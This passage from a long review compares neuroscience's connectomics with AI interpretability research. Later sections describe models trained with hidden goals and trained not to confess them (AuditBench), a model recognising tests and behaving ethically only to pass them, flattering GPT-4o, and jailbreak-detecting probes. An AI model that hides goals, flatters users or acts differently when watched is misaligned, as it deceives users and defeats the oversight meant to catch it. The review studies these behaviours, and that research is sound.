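Before slicing the tissue, Bae and colleagues used the calcium sensor GCaMP6s to record an estimated 75,909 neurons while the mouse watched videos. Experts then matched 15,439 neurons in the electron microscope images to their recordings, using blood vessels and cell bodies as landmarks. In 1979, Francis Crick gave "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue", along with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of something impossible. The mouse dataset has incomplete wiring and firing data, but it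 already shows that neurons that respond to similar things tend to connect to each other, across several layers and visual areas.

### From one worm to a whole fly brain

John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first connectome in 1986. It covered the roundworm *C. elegans*, which is a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) reports that they did the work by hand over a decade. The team had to combine images from several worms, and *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that the result still had a major gap in the wiring of the nerve cord. In 2021, another group finished eight worm connectomes in two years, 40 times as fast per worm.

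The table shows how the maps have grown. Its counts come from Bae and colleagues and from *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024).

| Tissue | Published | Neurons | Synapses | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 1986 | about 300 | about 10,000 | a decade, by hand |
| Part of an adult fly's brain | 2020 | about 20,000 | 14 million | 50 person-years of proofreading |
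| Whole adult fly brain | 2024 | 139,255 | 54.5 million | 33 person-years of proofreading |
| Mouse visual cortex (larger part of sample) | 2025 | 84,035 | 337 million | unfinished |

At the first worm team's pace, mapping a fly's brain would have taken more than 4,600 years. Machine learning made it feasible by letting people correct a draft instead of tracing every fibre. Machine learning also lowered the cost of the images. The team behind the partial fly brain had chosen slower, more expensive microscopy because images of separate slices were hard to align and trace. By the time Dorkenwald and colleagues began, better neural networks had largely removed that disadvantage, so they could use another group's images of slices, released in 2018. Their proofreading took about 0.6 person-years per million synapses, compared with 3.6 for the partial map, for similar accuracy.

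The fly map is incomplete at the level of single synapses. Software detected about 130 million synapses but could attach the receiving side to a proofread neuron for only 44.7% of them. Raising that figure to 50% would require proofreading more than 700,000 additional fragments. Dorkenwald and colleagues therefore usually count two neurons as connected only if they share at least five synapses. Members of the project also discovered that the images were mirror-reversed by looking at a structure that is normally larger on one side of the brain.

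Still, researchers have checked these results and built on them. They used the cell types in the partial map as a starting point for labelling the whole brain. Where the two maps overlap, they mostly agree on strong connections and on the number of cells of each type, although they were made from different flies with different microscopes. More than 50 laboratories joined the project, and some published findings from finished parts while proofreading continued. In June 2026, Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues used the same brain to trace how touch-sensitive bristles on a fly's head connect to the circuits that direct its legs to clean the right spot (*A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture*).

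A whole mouse brain is the next big target. The US National Institutes of Health, which also runs the BRAIN Initiative, has begun a project that Dorkenwald and colleagues expect to involve an exabyte of images, or 1,000 petabytes. At the pace of the cubic-millimetre project, imaging alone would take

(1,000 / 2) × 0.5 years = 250 years

Many more microscopes could shorten the imaging time, but no plausible number of people could proofread 70 million neurons by current methods. Jain and Lichtman write that many laboratories are still working out how to proofread at this scale, and that it will need far more automation.

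### What fly wiring predicts

A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strongly each synapse acts. To simulate a brain, researchers have to fill in the rest of an equation like this:

effect of A on B = sign × number of synapses × strength of one synapse

The sign is positive if A excites B and negative if A inhibits B. Researchers infer the sign from the chemical that A releases, which software can often identify from the images.

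*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024) simulates the whole fly brain using the same strength for every synapse. Each simulated neuron adds up its input, gradually loses what it has accumulated, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. When the researchers switched on the simulated neurons that sense sugar or water, the model correctly identified neurons that respond to taste and are needed to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons would make a feeding motor neuron fire, and the researchers confirmed this in real flies with optogenetics. It's surprising that such a crude model works, since an inhibitory synapse in a fly can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one, as Dorkenwald and colleagues point out.

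Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, fitted the missing values instead of assuming them. Their model covers the part of the visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that neurons of one type behave identically and that the wiring repeats across the eye. This left 734 unknown numbers, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds, compared with well over a million without the connectome.

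They set these numbers by training the model to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neural activity. They repeated the training 50 times from different starting points and compared the ten most accurate models with 26 published studies of real flies. Experimenters had established whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light or to dark, and the median prediction of the ten models was right for all 32. The models also identified T4 and T5, the two known families of motion-detecting neurons.

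Lappalainen and colleagues found that neither the connectome nor training on the task was enough by itself. A model with the real wiring but random values for the unknown parameters still predicted the preference for light or dark, but it predicted direction poorly. A trained model given only which cell types connect, without the detailed wiring, did badly.

Even together, they left more than one possibility. In some of the 50 models, a neuron called T4c preferred upward motion, as it does in real flies. In others it preferred downward motion or had no preference. The upward group estimated motion best on average, but only slightly better than the downward group (errors of 5.297 and 5.316). Recording T4c in a fly would show which group is correct, and would also pick out the models that are right about two of its input neurons. Finding the single measurement that will rule out the most explanations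 is a good use for a connectome.

Claims about the whole fly brain are less secure. Several analyses of the wiring found short paths between almost any two neurons, which could mean that signals spread widely. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* analysed how activity would develop over time and found mostly small, independent groups of neurons, where stimulating one group has little effect on the others. It concludes that researchers will have to perturb real neurons to find out. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the wiring to propose that six cell types help flies see shapes by responding to edges at particular angles, much like the cells Hubel and Wiesel found in cats. He presented this as a prediction for others to test.

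### What the worm's wiring leaves out

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, perturbed real neurons in the animal with the most mature connectome. They bred worms whose neurons all contained a light-sensitive protein and the calcium indicator GCaMP6s. In 113 worms, they activated one neuron in the head every 30 seconds and recorded how the others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head, and 1,310 passed a strict test for a reliable response.

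Neurons with a direct anatomical connection were more likely to affect each other than neurons joined only through intermediaries. But in many directly connected pairs, activating one neuron consistently had no effect on the other.

A signal can also reach a neuron by several indirect routes, so Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network and compared the simulation with their measurements. They took the strength of each connection from the connectome and its sign from gene expression. The predicted response sizes had an R² below zero, so they were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair. When the researchers fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements without adding connections, the agreement improved but was still poor.

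Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate without synapses. They release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. The neuron RID has few, weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when the team activated it. Three of them had no direct connection to RID, and the shortest indirect routes depended on single synapses that appear in only one of four worm connectomes. In mutant worms with defective neuropeptide release, the three responses shrank or disappeared. The mutants' signals also matched the wiring somewhat better overall. Peptides can even reverse the apparent sign of a connection. One sensory neuron has the machinery to inhibit its partner with glutamate, but excites it with a peptide instead.

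The connectome may not be responsible for the whole mismatch. The simulation relied on assumptions about timing and other properties of neurons, some of which may be wrong. The worms were immobilised during the recordings, and even when free they moved at less than a fifth of the normal speed, because the added genes affected their health. Peptides may also matter more in a worm than in a mammal, since they have less distance to cover. But the missing responses between directly connected neurons, and RID's effects on neurons it barely connects to, don't depend on the simulation.

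Brenner originally planned to relate the worm's genes, nervous system and behaviour. The project led to major discoveries about how cells develop and die, but Jain and Lichtman acknowledge that a grand synthesis has been elusive. They blame complexity, because evolution accumulates tweaks and makeshift solutions that resist a simple explanation. The atlas suggests a more specific reason, that the diagram omitted much of what determines the worm's behaviour, including the signs of many connections, the peptides, and how the worm's internal state and past experience change the strength of a synapse.

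Supporters of connectomics can fairly reply that nobody should have expected a wiring diagram to do all this. The worm has about 90,000 ordered pairs of neurons and roughly 10,000 synapses, so at least eight pairs in nine have no direct synapse. An experimenter studying how a touch makes the worm reverse can therefore start with a short list of candidates. Randi and colleagues themselves credit the connectome with revealing circuits that link sensation to movement and with constraining models of neural activity. Without it, they could not have recognised that RID's influence was unusual.

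Other papers now use their atlas as a reference. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* compares a simulation of the neurons that control crawling with the measured responses. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* groups neurons by how they synchronise in a simulation based on the wiring, and finds that the groups differ from those in the measured signals. This is further evidence that the wiring and the signals contain different information.

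### When every weight is known

Unlike the worm's wiring diagram, an artificial network's weights include the sign and exact strength of every connection, and no signals travel outside those connections. Lappalainen and colleagues tested how much knowing the strengths helps by building small networks that recognise handwritten digits, then trying to recreate each one from partial information about its wiring. When they knew only which units were connected, the copy's activity had a median correlation of 0.85 with the original's if 10% of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 if 80% did. When they also had rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 in every case.

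Jain and Lichtman propose that neuroscientists should judge their understanding of a circuit partly by whether they can simulate its activity and predict the effect of a perturbation. Those standards are demanding for a brain, but anyone who can run a language model already meets them, because the model's weights are known exactly and don't have to be estimated. Interpretability researchers also want an account that is short enough for a person to follow and that covers inputs nobody has tried. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording found the same gap between simulating a system and understanding it when they studied a microprocessor whose wiring was completely known.

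One obstacle is that a single unit takes part in many computations. InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to both cats and cars. A large weight from that unit could help the network recognise either or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the weight alone.

The effect of a weight also depends on the input. Suppose a hidden unit H computes x − 2y but outputs zero if the result is negative, as units in many networks do, and the network's output is 3H.

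| x | y | H | Output | Output if x rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 15 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights are 1, −2 and 3 in both rows, but raising x by 1 adds 3 to the output in the first row and nothing in the second, where y has switched H off. With 50 such units there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of on and off, about a million billion, and each can give the same weights a different overall effect. In language models, attention heads also compute from the text how much each word draws on each earlier one, so some of the effective wiring doesn't exist until the model receives a prompt.

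The problem is easier for one prompt at a time. In the first row of the table, H is on, so the network reduces to 3x − 6y, and each input's contribution is easy to calculate. Anthropic's researchers use a version of this idea to draw *attribution graphs*, the method behind their account of the Dallas question. They first train a substitute for parts of the model that does the same job using features instead of units. They then run the prompt and hold the attention pattern fixed, so that each feature's direct contribution to a later one is its activation multiplied by a fixed number. They keep only the larger contributions. The resulting wiring diagram shows the connections used for that prompt, such as the one from "Texas" to "Austin".

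A connectome covers every situation the animal might face but doesn't show which connections are active, whereas an attribution graph shows active connections for a single prompt. Another question about Texas may need a different graph. Because the attention pattern is fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to "Dallas". Its features have the same uncertainties as those of a sparse autoencoder, and they belong to a substitute that only approximates the original model. Researchers therefore still have to test the graph by ablating or steering features in the original.

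## Interpretability's own tools against the same tests (2013 to 2026)

Since 2013, interpretability researchers have adopted a new main method every few years, and attribution graphs are among the most recent. Neuroscientists needed nearly a century to get from a single wire to Neuropixels. The faster pace could reflect progress, or it could mean that researchers abandon each method before anyone knows how well it works. The most useful evidence comes from 2025 and 2026, when several groups tested new methods against old ones on tasks with known answers.

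### Thirteen years of methods

| Method | What it drew on | Usual measure of success | What later work showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visualization and saliency maps (from 2013) | Studies of what visual neurons respond to | Whether the pictures made sense | Some maps still looked plausible after researchers randomised the weights |
| Probes | Decoding of brain scans | Accuracy on new inputs | A model may not use what a probe can read |
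| Circuits (from 2020) | Single-unit studies, ablation and patching | How much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces | Procedures recur across models more reliably than components do |
| Sparse autoencoders (from 2023) | Sparse coding, and the idea that features are directions | Reconstruction error for a given number of active items | Simple probes often do better on practical tasks |
| Attribution graphs (from 2025) | SAE-style features and circuits | Whether steering a feature has the predicted effect | The graphs inherit the uncertainties of their features |

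The early methods produced pictures. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus showed that the first layers of an image classifier respond to simple patterns and later layers to more complex ones. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) credits them with using their method to find the best classifier of its time. Other researchers then found single units that respond to recognisable objects. According to Hu and colleagues, a 2018 study showed that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much the network depended on it, but later experiments found that changing some of these units does alter the output. Researchers therefore revisited the early claims and kept a narrower version of them.

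In 2021, two studies similarly corrected how researchers interpreted probe results. One found that models encode grammatical and other linguistic properties even when their task doesn't require them. The other found that a probe's accuracy doesn't reliably track how much the model depends on the information the probe detects.

Some old ideas survive inside newer tools. The exact way to measure a connection's importance is to patch it and see how the output changes, but doing this for every connection in a large model takes too long. *Attribution patching*, from 2023, estimates the effect by multiplying the change in a value by the slope of the output at the starting point. This estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the output is zero until some value passes 2 and then rises one for one, and a patch moves the value from 4 to 0. The output really falls by 2. But the slope at 4 is 1, so attribution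 patching predicts a fall of 4 × 1 = 4. *Integrated gradients*, a saliency method from 2017, averages the slope along the whole path from 4 to 0. That average is 0.5, which gives the correct answer:

4 × 0.5 = 2

Some of the best circuit-finding methods now combine the two, so a technique from the saliency period is still useful. Researchers are also studying neurons again, after many had given them up in favour of features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) builds circuits from neurons using a newer attribution method, which it checks against published scores for integrated gradients.

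### Testing the dictionary against a simple probe

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) attracted more effort than any other recent method. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to study the basic science of SAEs and to scale them to larger models. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the same team tested whether SAEs helped with the practical task of detecting when a user wants a language model to do something harmful.

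They compared two kinds of probe on the model Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe learns a weighted sum of all the activations in a layer, while a sparse SAE probe uses only one or a few dictionary items. The team expected the linear probe to do well on prompts like those in its training data, but thought the SAE probe might do better on unfamiliar prompts. If a few items captured harmful intent, a probe restricted to them would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

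To test this, they trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts, some containing *jailbreaks*, text added to get a model to comply with a harmful request. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with different jailbreaks. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous-sounding sentence in capitals.

The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes that used one SAE item couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 items fit it but did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to have an advantage. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

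Part of the problem was that the SAE had lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's score fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A reconstruction with a small error can therefore still leave out information that matters.

The SAEs did help in one way. One SAE feature seemed to respond to question marks, which led the team to discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. A probe could therefore have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team corrected the data before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the final scores understate what the SAEs contributed. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could also detect such flaws.

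One task can't settle whether a tool is useful, and harmful intent may be too vague to correspond to a few items even in a perfect dictionary. But Kantamneni's team tested probes on a wide range of datasets, and Smith and colleagues summarise the results as showing that SAE probes rarely outperformed baselines, and mainly when many of the training labels were wrong. Researchers at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology. In *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni's team reports that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when the researchers looked harder for a good baseline, which should worry anyone reading older papers.

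### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

After these results, the team reduced its work on SAEs. It said they remained useful for exploration but the field had probably invested too much in them. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change. The team would work on specific safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, and would measure progress with *proxy tasks*. These are objective tests on current models that should indicate progress towards an aim for future models. One example is finding a goal that someone has trained a model to hide.

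The team criticized its own work on SAEs, which had taken up much of 2024. It had improved the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active items, but it couldn't tell from a lower error what SAEs could do. It now recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or probing, and building new ones only when those fail. Nanda (2025) made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

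Critics think this gives up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that interpretability methods will have to compete with methods that don't use the model's internals, so researchers will end up keeping whatever improves a score, whether or not it helps anyone understand the network. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody could have planned the most important breakthroughs around their uses, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

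The second objection is a good reason for some researchers to ignore practical tasks, but it doesn't justify a whole field doing so for years. The first is harder to answer, because a linear probe can detect harmful intent almost perfectly without explaining how the model represents it. Google DeepMind replies that a proxy task can test understanding directly, for example by requiring researchers to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from behaving deceptively. That works if researchers choose such tasks. The critics don't mention another problem, which is that results will be no easier to compare than before if each project picks its own proxy task. Other people have to reuse the tasks for results to accumulate.

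### MIB, a measure that stays fixed

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) for that kind of reuse. It covers four language models, from GPT-2 to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Its tasks include the "Mary and John" sentences, arithmetic and school science questions. Every prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual prompt for patching, and final scores come from test data that competitors can't see.

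One part of the benchmark tests how well a method finds circuits. The researchers keep a proposed circuit running on the original prompt and replace everything outside it with values from the counterfactual prompt. They then measure the *gap*, which is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the answer that fits the counterfactual. The circuit's *faithfulness* is

f = (circuit's gap − gap with everything replaced) / (full model's gap − gap with everything replaced)

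If the full model's gap is 5 and the gap with everything replaced is −5, a circuit with a gap of 3 has a faithfulness of 8/10, or 0.8. Since a larger circuit can more easily reproduce the model, the benchmark tests each method at circuit sizes from 0.1% of the network's connections upwards. CMD is the average distance of faithfulness from 1 across these sizes, so lower is better. CPR is the average faithfulness, which can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that normally lower the correct answer's score.

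On the "Mary and John" sentences in GPT-2, the best methods had a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03, far better than the 0.75 for random circuits. On the harder science questions in Llama, the best score was 0.18. The methods clearly differed in performance, and attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average.

Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a network they had trained to contain a known circuit, and the methods ranked differently there. Patching each connection exactly, which had the best CMD on GPT-2, scored only 0.28 at picking out the planted connections, where 0.5 is chance. One version of attribution patching with integrated gradients scored 0.81. The team ran the exact method on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain some of its low score. Even so, a method can find circuits that reproduce a model's behaviour well and still do badly at identifying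 a known mechanism.

The benchmark's other part tests whether a method can find where a model represents one piece of information. For example, adding the units digits in 17 + 25 carries a one to the tens, while in 30 + 47 it carries nothing. If researchers have found the part of the activation that represents the carry, copying it from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. No method could do this reliably, perhaps because the models have no carry variable.

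Methods did better with facts about cities. The table gives the percentage of swaps in Llama 3.1 that had the expected effect and no other, averaged over layers. The last row comes from a competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| Selected SAE items | 64 | 50 | 55 |
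| Selected neurons | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| Directions trained for the purpose | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| New method from the competition | 84 | 70 | 72 |

SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons, which agrees with Google DeepMind's results even though the test is quite different. Directions trained for the purpose have an advantage because their target is specified in advance.

Because the measure is fixed, readers can see from the last row how much a new method improved on the old ones. Arad and colleagues are cautious about that improvement, however. The more flexible a method is, the more easily it can construct a variable that the model doesn't use, as researchers had already learned from probes. The results for circuits were also more mixed than their summary suggests. Three teams entered eight methods, and many entries covered only some of the tasks. One new method had a CMD of 0.57 on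 a task where the best earlier method had scored 0.01.

Researchers were still using the benchmark in October 2026. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares a new method, JuntaLearner, with an earlier one, MAttr, on 12 combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits favoured the correct answer more strongly than the full model did. JuntaLearner did better on CMD, which penalises this, averaging about 0.24 against about 0.92 for MAttr (lower is better). Reporting only one of the two scores could therefore have made either method look better.

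This is an improvement on 2020, when Olah and colleagues wrote that the field had no agreed way to evaluate results. But the benchmark tests only whether a method can locate a mechanism. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that hardly anyone has benchmarked the next step, explaining what the located components do. It also cites evidence that comparing an AI system's explanations with published ones is unreliable, because the system may have memorised the publications.

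### Hunting for planted behaviours

Auditing a model that has been given a hidden goal tests explanation more directly. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained such a model, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Because the goal was planted, their answers could be checked against it. Google DeepMind counts extracting a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs. But results from a single model can't show which tools work in general.

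In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models with hidden behaviours so that they could compare tools fairly. The 14 behaviours included flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. The researchers planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B by training it either on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or on documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

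The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and use one other tool, and then it made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The investigator ran 896 audits with each tool, 16 per model.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |
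| Chat, plus many prefilled openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many samples of the target writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many samples of the target continuing plain text | 58.0% |

The last three tools need no access to the model's activations. They succeeded because a helper model wrote a large and varied set of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the tools did no better than chat.

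Tools that examine a model's internals helped mainly with the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these targets, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations, and SAEs gave little benefit for any group. *Activation oracles*, a recent method in which a language model describes another model's activations in words, were among the best of these tools.

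The low scores partly reflect the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues found cases where a tool produced accurate clues but the investigator ignored them, lost them among irrelevant output or drew the wrong conclusion. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools. The sample is also smaller than the 896 attempts suggest, because they cover only 14 behaviours in one base model.

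A more basic concern is that planted behaviours may not resemble natural ones. If researchers plant a flaw by training a model on documents that describe it, a tool may be detecting traces of the description, which would be absent if the flaw had developed in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says that results from these audits can vary greatly with how researchers trained the target, and that nobody knows whether the results transfer to behaviours that arise naturally.

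Researchers have an even more exact record of the true features when they generate the activations themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features and trained SAEs on it, but the SAEs recovered only 9% of the features. Activations in a real model may have a different structure, but a method that misses most of the known features in artificial data needs strong evidence before anyone trusts it on a real model.

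### A safety test that stopped working

If safety assessments used these tools, that would be good evidence that people outside the laboratories that invented them find them valuable. In August 2025, Potts, a supporter of interpretability, wrote that he still had no success story. His example was GPT-4o, which had become extremely flattering towards its users. As far as the public knew, its developer found the problem by observing the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and instructions, without using circuits or features.

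A better candidate appeared later that year, when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts to find a direction for awareness of being tested. When the team subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

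Here interpretability changed the result of a real assessment, which no benchmark score can show. The case also fits the pattern of the previous year, since a direction from one pair of prompts worked at least as well as the SAEs the team tried. But the 8% is hard to interpret, because some of the bad behaviour might come from the steering rather than the model's true tendencies. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty. One way to check is to subtract random directions of the same size. If that raised the rate as much, awareness of the test would not explain the change.

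The people who used the tool worked for the company that made the model. To use it themselves, outside evaluators would have needed access to the model's activations, whereas anyone can order a Neuropixels probe.

### Is the turnover healthy?

SAEs provide a strong case for the view that researchers abandon methods before calibrating them. The method spread quickly after 2023, and its designers compared new versions mainly by reconstruction error. Careful comparisons with simple probes came in 2025, after one leading team had worked on SAEs for much of a year. By contrast, the makers of GCaMP compared each candidate sensor with an older one on the same plates, and used an electrode to check the finished versions.

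But researchers did re-measure SAEs and published the disappointing results, so SAEs aren't a case of churn in the strict sense. Google DeepMind also kept using SAEs where they worked, and trained a new suite for Gemma 3. Nobody has re-measured most of the individual findings, so researchers know much more about how well SAEs perform in general than about which of the millions of feature labels are right.

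Potts defends the turnover. He wants the field to stay "creative, chaotic", with careful theory alongside wild experiments. He argues that dismissing a line of work early is risky, because neural networks, text generation and reinforcement learning were all unfashionable before they became central to AI. But his examples are all successes, and a list of unfashionable topics that stayed unproductive would be much longer. His case for more theory and more results that improve models is stronger, because those would give later researchers something to build on.

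Hu and colleagues give a reason to expect even a healthy field to keep changing how it explains things. Neuroscientists first tried to explain perception with single selective neurons, then with patterns across populations, and then with the way those patterns change over time. Each change split a broad question, such as how the brain recognises objects, into more precise ones. Interpretability may be doing the same as it moves from units to features to circuits. They think results will accumulate only if researchers also agree on what each kind of evidence can establish. For example, an ablation may show that a component matters without showing what it does.

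### Does interpretability already have a paradigm?

The turnover in methods would matter less if researchers already shared the ideas behind them. Kuhn called such a shared body of ideas, techniques and model results a *paradigm*. Researchers use it to decide which problems to work on and what counts as a solution. Olah and colleagues had described interpretability as a field without one. In a later online debate, one side argued that interpretability has always had a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience.

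By this account, neuroscience and interpretability share the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many units, that several representations can overlap in the same units, and that complex representations are built from simpler ones. They also share methods, including finding the inputs that excite a unit most, intervening on units, and reducing the activity of many units to a few dimensions. Their exemplary results look alike too. In 2005, neuroscientists reported a neuron that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021, interpretability researchers reported an artificial neuron that responded to Donald Trump.

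A commenter with a background in neuroscience was only partly persuaded. Many of these ideas don't belong to neuroscience alone, because they date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when the same people often worked on brains, psychology and AI. Ablation isn't distinctive to neuroscience either, since nearly every experimental science increases or decreases something to see what happens. The commenter found some narrower parallels more convincing, such as searching for loops in a low-dimensional picture of the activity. If one has to name a paradigm other than machine learning, computational neuroscience may meet the low standard of being the best candidate.

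If the paradigm exists, SAEs and probes are rival ways to find directions that represent something, and evidence about one bears on the other. The comparisons of 2025 support this, because researchers could test both on the same task and interpret the results in the same terms. But if models represent important things in some form other than directions, most of the methods in the table of cities would fail together because they share an assumption, and comparing them wouldn't reveal why. The failure to find a carry when models do addition could be an early example, though the models may add in another way.

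Neuroscience can also supply a more specific theory. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel and that information becomes available to all of them when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues used the theory to guide an interpretability tool for language models. Their work fits Colaço and Robins's argument that beliefs about a system shape the tools people choose to study it.

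Neuroscientists still dispute the theory as an account of consciousness, but researchers can use a tool based on it without settling that question. The theory is useful here because it makes predictions that a general search for features doesn't. If a language model has something like a workspace, disrupting it should damage tasks that combine several kinds of information much more than routine ones. Equal damage to both would suggest that the tool had found a part of the network that matters for everything, which an ordinary ablation could have shown.

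## Whether the precedent carries over to artificial networks

The history of neuroscience is a guide to interpretability only if the two fields are alike in the ways that matter. The argument that they are has four premises:

1. Researchers in both fields face the same gaps between what they can observe and what they want to explain.
2. Better access to the system doesn't close those gaps.
3. The system stays the same long enough for findings to build up.
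4. The pace of research depends on people.

Someone who accepts all four claims should expect interpretability to progress under much the same conditions as neuroscience, and about as slowly. The claims about gaps and access apply fairly well to artificial networks, but those about stability and pace are only partly true of them.

### The same gaps in reasoning

Hu and colleagues organise the comparison into principles. One, which applies to every study, is that what researchers find depends partly on how they measure it. Each of the others concerns a question that researchers can easily mistake for one they have already answered.

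| Question | In brains | In artificial networks |
|---|---|---|
| Is a neuron, a feature, a circuit or a whole population the right thing to study? | Prefrontal activity still reveals details of the task after researchers exclude the selective neurons | A unit's selectivity can be a poor guide to its importance |
| Does the system use the information? | Researchers can read an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise it | Models encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require |
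| What does the part do? | Silencing a finch's Nif disrupts its song, but the song recovers after Nif is gone | Later layers partly make up for an ablated head |
| How do the parts depend on each other? | One side of a mouse's premotor cortex can restore the other side's plan | |
| What stays the same when other things change? | | An algorithm can outlast the heads that carry it out |

Hu and colleagues give no examples for the two empty cells, so the parallel is best supported for the first three questions. To find out what a part does, they recommend stating a hypothesis about its operation and working out what else should follow from it. For instance, if a head copies names, ablating it should worsen performance on sentences that repeat a name but not on arithmetic. If the head only supplies a signal that later layers always need, ablation should worsen performance on both.

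One objection is that any science that explains a whole by its parts has these gaps. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that such explanations are common in biology, physics, cognitive science and economics. *A dynamical perspective*, an article on gene activity in single cells, reports that work in its field has revealed a lot about development and disease but often lacks a satisfying account of the networks that control genes.

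The objection is right that the general gaps don't make neuroscience a better precedent than genetics, which largely overcame its problem with small samples by pooling data. The case for neuroscience rests on more specific similarities. For example, spike sorters and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can fail in the same ways, and so can optogenetics and activation patching when they produce activity that would never occur naturally.

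Williams and colleagues also doubt that a complex system has one correct division into parts. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a basic event or explain it by the channels in its membrane, depending on the purpose. If Williams and colleagues are right, the move from units to features doesn't mean that studying units was a mistake, but researchers still have to check whichever description they use.

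### A chip with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience's methods to a system that engineers already understood, to find out whether complete access would be enough. The idea came from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who had asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio. Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. An Atari games console used a nearly identical version.

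Another team had already dissolved the chip's casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) were connected. The simulation gives the state of every transistor and wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They simulated the first ten seconds of each game starting up, with nobody playing, and counted a spike each time a transistor turned on.

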